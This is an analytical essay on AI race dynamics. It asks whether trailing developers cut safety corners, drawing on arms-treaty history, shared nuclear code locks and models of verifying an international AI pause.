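1. Weaker or trailing states have abandoned restraints more often than other states.
2. They did so because they were behind.
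3. Being behind affects AI developers in the same way.
4. A larger lead for a careful developer therefore makes AI safer.

If each of the argument's four steps were 70 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be only 24 percent. Some of the steps look less than 70 percent likely.

### Where the argument is weakest

The claim that trailing states abandon restraints more often is only partly true. Morrow found that power made little difference to how well states followed the laws of war, although losing states did somewhat worse. If lawful withdrawals and refusals to sign also count as abandoning restraints, several strong states did so too. The claim holds best for laggards that are dissatisfied and strong enough to gain by breaking a limit, as Germany and Japan were between the world wars.

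There is even less evidence that being behind was the cause. If it were, states should become less restrained as they decline and more restrained as they recover. But Germany's violations grew as it recovered from defeat, and Russia stayed in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe while its army was at its weakest. The first states to use gas were all ahead of their victims in chemistry.

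There is little direct evidence about AI developers, and it is mixed. Trailing companies had worse safety ratings in late 2026, but a year earlier there was almost no relationship between position and rating. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people responded more to a rival's unsafe move than to their own position. Fear of losing a lead can also weaken restraint. President Trump signed an order on voluntary model reviews in June 2026. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a White House ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could reduce America's technological lead, Newsday reported.

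Even if being behind makes AI developers reckless, a larger lead will not help unless the leader uses the extra time for safety. But a larger lead could make AI safer even if laggards are no more reckless than leaders, because the leader would not need to cut corners to stay in front, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Supporters of a larger lead therefore need evidence that the leader would slow down, whether or not the military record shows that laggards are more reckless.

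### How AI differs from a weapons limit

A battleship above the treaty limit mainly endangers the rival's navy. Unsafe AI might also harm its maker, which should make a laggard less likely to cut corners on safety than the treaty record suggests. How much less likely depends on how bad the laggard expects a disaster to be. The capable, mildly hostile laggard in the earlier calculation has a 30 percent chance of winning if it avoids disaster and a 10 percent risk of causing one. It gambles if it thinks disaster would be less than 6.4 times as bad as victory would be good, and concedes if it thinks disaster would be ten times as bad.

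Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 artificial general intelligence projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They also fear that officials who do take those concerns seriously could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival.

Companies also answer to courts, customers and staff, whereas no court could reliably punish Germany or Japan for building forbidden weapons. This too should make a trailing company more careful than a trailing state. But the pressure is probably stronger on leaders, because a company with few customers has less business to lose and one without a safety team has fewer employees likely to object. The struggling companies that Harris and Bromiley studied misreported their accounts despite courts and auditors. Such pressure may therefore make all companies more careful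 while widening the difference between leaders and laggards.

Most restraints on AI are rules that companies wrote for themselves, so no treaty partner can retaliate when a company drops one. Fear of retaliation helped to restrain states in war, and without it both laggards and leaders are more likely to cut corners than the treaty record suggests. OpenAI and Google have reserved the right to relax some safeguards if rivals lack comparable ones, so a company that drops a safeguard still risks a milder response. Self-made rules also avoid the resentment that Germans felt towards the Versailles treaty, though the American limits on chip sales to China do not, since a rival imposed them.

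Positions in AI change within months, while Germany and Japan spent many years in second place or worse. A laggard that expects another chance soon has less reason to take a desperate gamble. But skipping a month of tests is more tempting when the gap is only a few months, so rapid change probably makes small shortcuts more likely. Leaders in AI also lose ground often, and there is little military evidence about what an actor does just after that happens.

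### Five policies and the explanations behind them

People who disagree about why competitors cut corners will favour different remedies, and each remedy can backfire.

| Suspected cause of the danger | Policy | Lowers risk if | Raises risk if |
|---|---|---|---|
| One competitor is careless by nature | Widen the careful one's lead | The leader uses the time for safety, and the laggard is too weak for a gamble to work | The leader uses it for speed, or the laggard acts before it is shut out |
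| Being behind makes a competitor reckless | Let the laggard catch up | It is hostile and already capable, and would learn to build more safely | It was too weak to compete before |
| The laggard lacks safety knowledge | Share safety methods | It would have deployed anyway, and uses them | They persuade it to deploy something it was holding back |
| Each side fears the other's victory | Reduce hostility | The rival is hostile mainly out of fear | The rival wants to expand and sees an opening |
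| Each side expects the other to race | Verify conduct | Inspectors find cheating in time for the other side to respond | Weak inspections create false confidence |

### Widening the lead or closing it

A lead may last longer than its length in months suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a race between two countries and assumes that a rival six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. In the model, this requires the rival to get 81 percent of its progress at first by learning from the leader's work. As the rival gets closer, it has less left to learn, so it slows down. Neither the 12 months nor the 81 percent is a measurement, but the reasoning supports better security against copying and theft, which would give a careful leader more time.

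A leader that slows down at the wrong time can still make the race more dangerous. Gan tests two domestic safety rules that reduce the risk from the leader's own systems but increase the total risk if the rival keeps racing. Both rules slow the leader mostly at a late stage, when systems are very powerful and the rival can catch up.

The opposite policy, helping the laggard catch up, makes the race safer in the model by Stafford and colleagues only if the laggard is both hostile and capable. If such a laggard is about to gamble, other countries could reduce the risk by helping it catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. A country that misjudged the laggard's hostility or ability could easily choose the wrong policy.

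History gives little reason to expect a laggard to become more restrained as it catches up. Japan won better terms in the London naval treaty of 1930, then gave notice four years later that it was leaving the treaty system. But the naval record is a poor test of this policy for AI, because in the model greater knowledge lets a state compete more safely, whereas a navy does not become less dangerous to others when its designers learn more.

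More radically, every laboratory could close the gap by publishing its discoveries immediately. In Gan's model of three racing laboratories, none could then get ahead, so all would slow to the pace of a common rule, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 6 percent. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some research private. Stafford and colleagues also warn that greater openness could strengthen a weak laggard enough for it to compete.

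### Coded locks for a rival's bombs

The United States has sometimes helped its rivals make their nuclear weapons safer. Its best-known attempt concerned permissive action links (PALs), which are coded locks on the weapons. A PAL prevents a crew from arming or launching a weapon until someone enters the right code, which the crew's superiors can withhold until they decide to use the weapon. The earliest PALs were little more than combination locks in the firing system. Later ones encrypt settings that the warhead needs to explode properly, and some designs wreck the weapon if anyone tampers with it.

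A permissive action link (PAL), a code lock on a nuclear weapon, protects against thieves and rogue officers, but it does not stop a launch that the national leadership has ordered. It also trades some performance for safety, because a crew that never received its code could not fire. President Eisenhower had given American commanders in Europe advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Stafford and colleagues note that he wanted them to be able to stop a Soviet invasion even if they lost contact with him, though he knew this made an unintended nuclear war more likely. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

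An unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities, so the United States had an interest in securing Soviet weapons as well as its own. In the early 1960s it shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). The United States gave up little by sharing them, since a lock does not make a bomb more powerful.

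In a 2024 study of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined why some transfers of this kind succeeded and others failed. He concluded that the outcome depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises his study.

| Rival | Technology | Trust | Outcome |
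|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | Basic coded locks | Low | The United States shared basic designs |
| Russia, 1990s | Systems for protecting warheads and nuclear material | Higher | The two countries' laboratories worked together for years |
| China, 1990s | More advanced coded locks | Low | The United States refused to help |

Soviet engineers could design a simple lock of their own once they knew that such a device existed and roughly how it worked. An advanced lock is part of the warhead, so explaining how to build one may reveal how the warhead works. For this reason, the Clinton administration turned down a Chinese request for information on nuclear weapon locks, known as permissive action links (PALs). American and Russian weapons scientists, by contrast, began visiting each other's laboratories in 1992 and built trust as they worked together.

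The country receiving help may be suspicious too. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, but Pakistan developed its own coded locks. Pakistani officials reportedly feared that American locks might contain a hidden switch that could disable the weapons.

These cases fit Ding's explanation, but they are few and differed in other ways. Russia was short of money in the 1990s, for example, and the United States paid for much of the work. It is also unclear how much the early sharing of PALs improved safety, because Soviet leaders already kept their warheads under tight control and might have developed locks without American help. Still, the United States helped the Soviet Union with safety at the height of the Cold War, so deep hostility does not rule out this kind of cooperation.

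### Which AI safety methods a leader could share

A written procedure for testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon resembles a simple lock. A rival's engineers could follow the procedure without installing foreign software, and the leader could share it without revealing how it trains its models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* suggests that shared protocols and verification research may be suitable for cooperation.

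Other AI safety methods are as risky to share as the advanced locks, or riskier. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, including to an army, so a leader that shared it could lose part of its lead. The tests can also be risky to share if they describe how to make a weapon.

A laggard can also lack safeguards when the methods are public. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published their safety frameworks, but several trailing companies still had none of their own in mid-2026. Sharing more methods would do little for a company that does not want to spend time or computing power on them.

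Sharing can also encourage riskier behaviour (risk compensation), though models differ on how serious this is. In one of Gan's examples, more productive safety research would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if laboratories kept the same pace. The laboratories speed up in response, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress on safety makes joint restraint easier to sustain, because firms that keep pace with safety knowledge can then advance faster without danger.

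Gan's laboratories are already racing, so better safety methods still leave them safer overall. Sharing these methods is more dangerous when a rival is holding back for fear of an accident, as in the example from Stafford and colleagues. A leader deciding what to share therefore needs to know whether that fear is restraining its rival.

### Reassuring a rival

Reducing enmity never increases the risk in the model by Stafford and colleagues, but the model does not include how a leader would reduce enmity or what the leader would have to give up. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could reassure its rivals by limiting its own conduct, and argues that the United States would do this for its own benefit.

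Limits that bind only the government might not convince anyone. The Pentagon has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. *Demonstrating Restraint* also reports that after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed people at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers connected the company's abilities with those of the United States more broadly. China may therefore judge American intentions partly by what American companies build.

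Reassurance is most likely to work when a rival is hostile out of fear. Gorbachev accepted deeper arms cuts as relations with the West improved. Concessions to Germany in the early 1930s did not have that effect, because Hitler wanted more territory as well as security.

### Checking that a rival has paused

A careful developer acting alone can reduce the danger only to a limited extent. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent if just one of Gan's three laboratories slowed to the pace of a common rule, and to 6 percent if the rule bound all three.

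If the competitors are rival countries, each will want proof that the other is keeping to the rule. Gan finds that such proof becomes harder to get during a long pause if both countries keep installing chips. A country that secretly restarts development can use the extra chips to progress faster, which leaves the other less time to notice and respond. In Gan's example, the time a trailing country would need to catch the paused leader falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to less than six months after two years.

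As that time shrinks, it takes more monitoring to deter cheating. Eventually the cost of monitoring exceeds what one of the countries gains from the agreement. This happens after about 19 months in the example, or about 25 if each country also does extra safety research that the other can verify. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, has proposed a five-year pause.

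The exact dates depend on Gan's assumed costs and payoffs. He counts the resources spent on inspections but not the military secrets inspectors might learn, so he may underestimate the downsides of monitoring. Limiting new chips as well as new models would stop the time to respond from shrinking, although China would probably refuse such a limit.

Letting a laggard catch up could also make a later agreement harder to enforce. If a country six months behind had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up while the leader paused, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A wide lead makes the laggard's cheating less dangerous, but it gives the laggard more to fear if the leader cheats. Gan assumes that the time available to respond to a cheating leader stays fixed at 12 months. If that time also shrank, the agreement could fail sooner.

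An arms agreement needs someone to act on the violations that inspectors find. Allied inspectors uncovered most of Germany's early violations after the First World War, but Britain and France grew less willing to punish them. If inspectors found a secret training run in one country during an AI pause, the other country's most obvious response would be to restart its own development. That threat might deter cheating, but carrying it out would end the pause, and both sides would resume the race with more chips than they had when they stopped.
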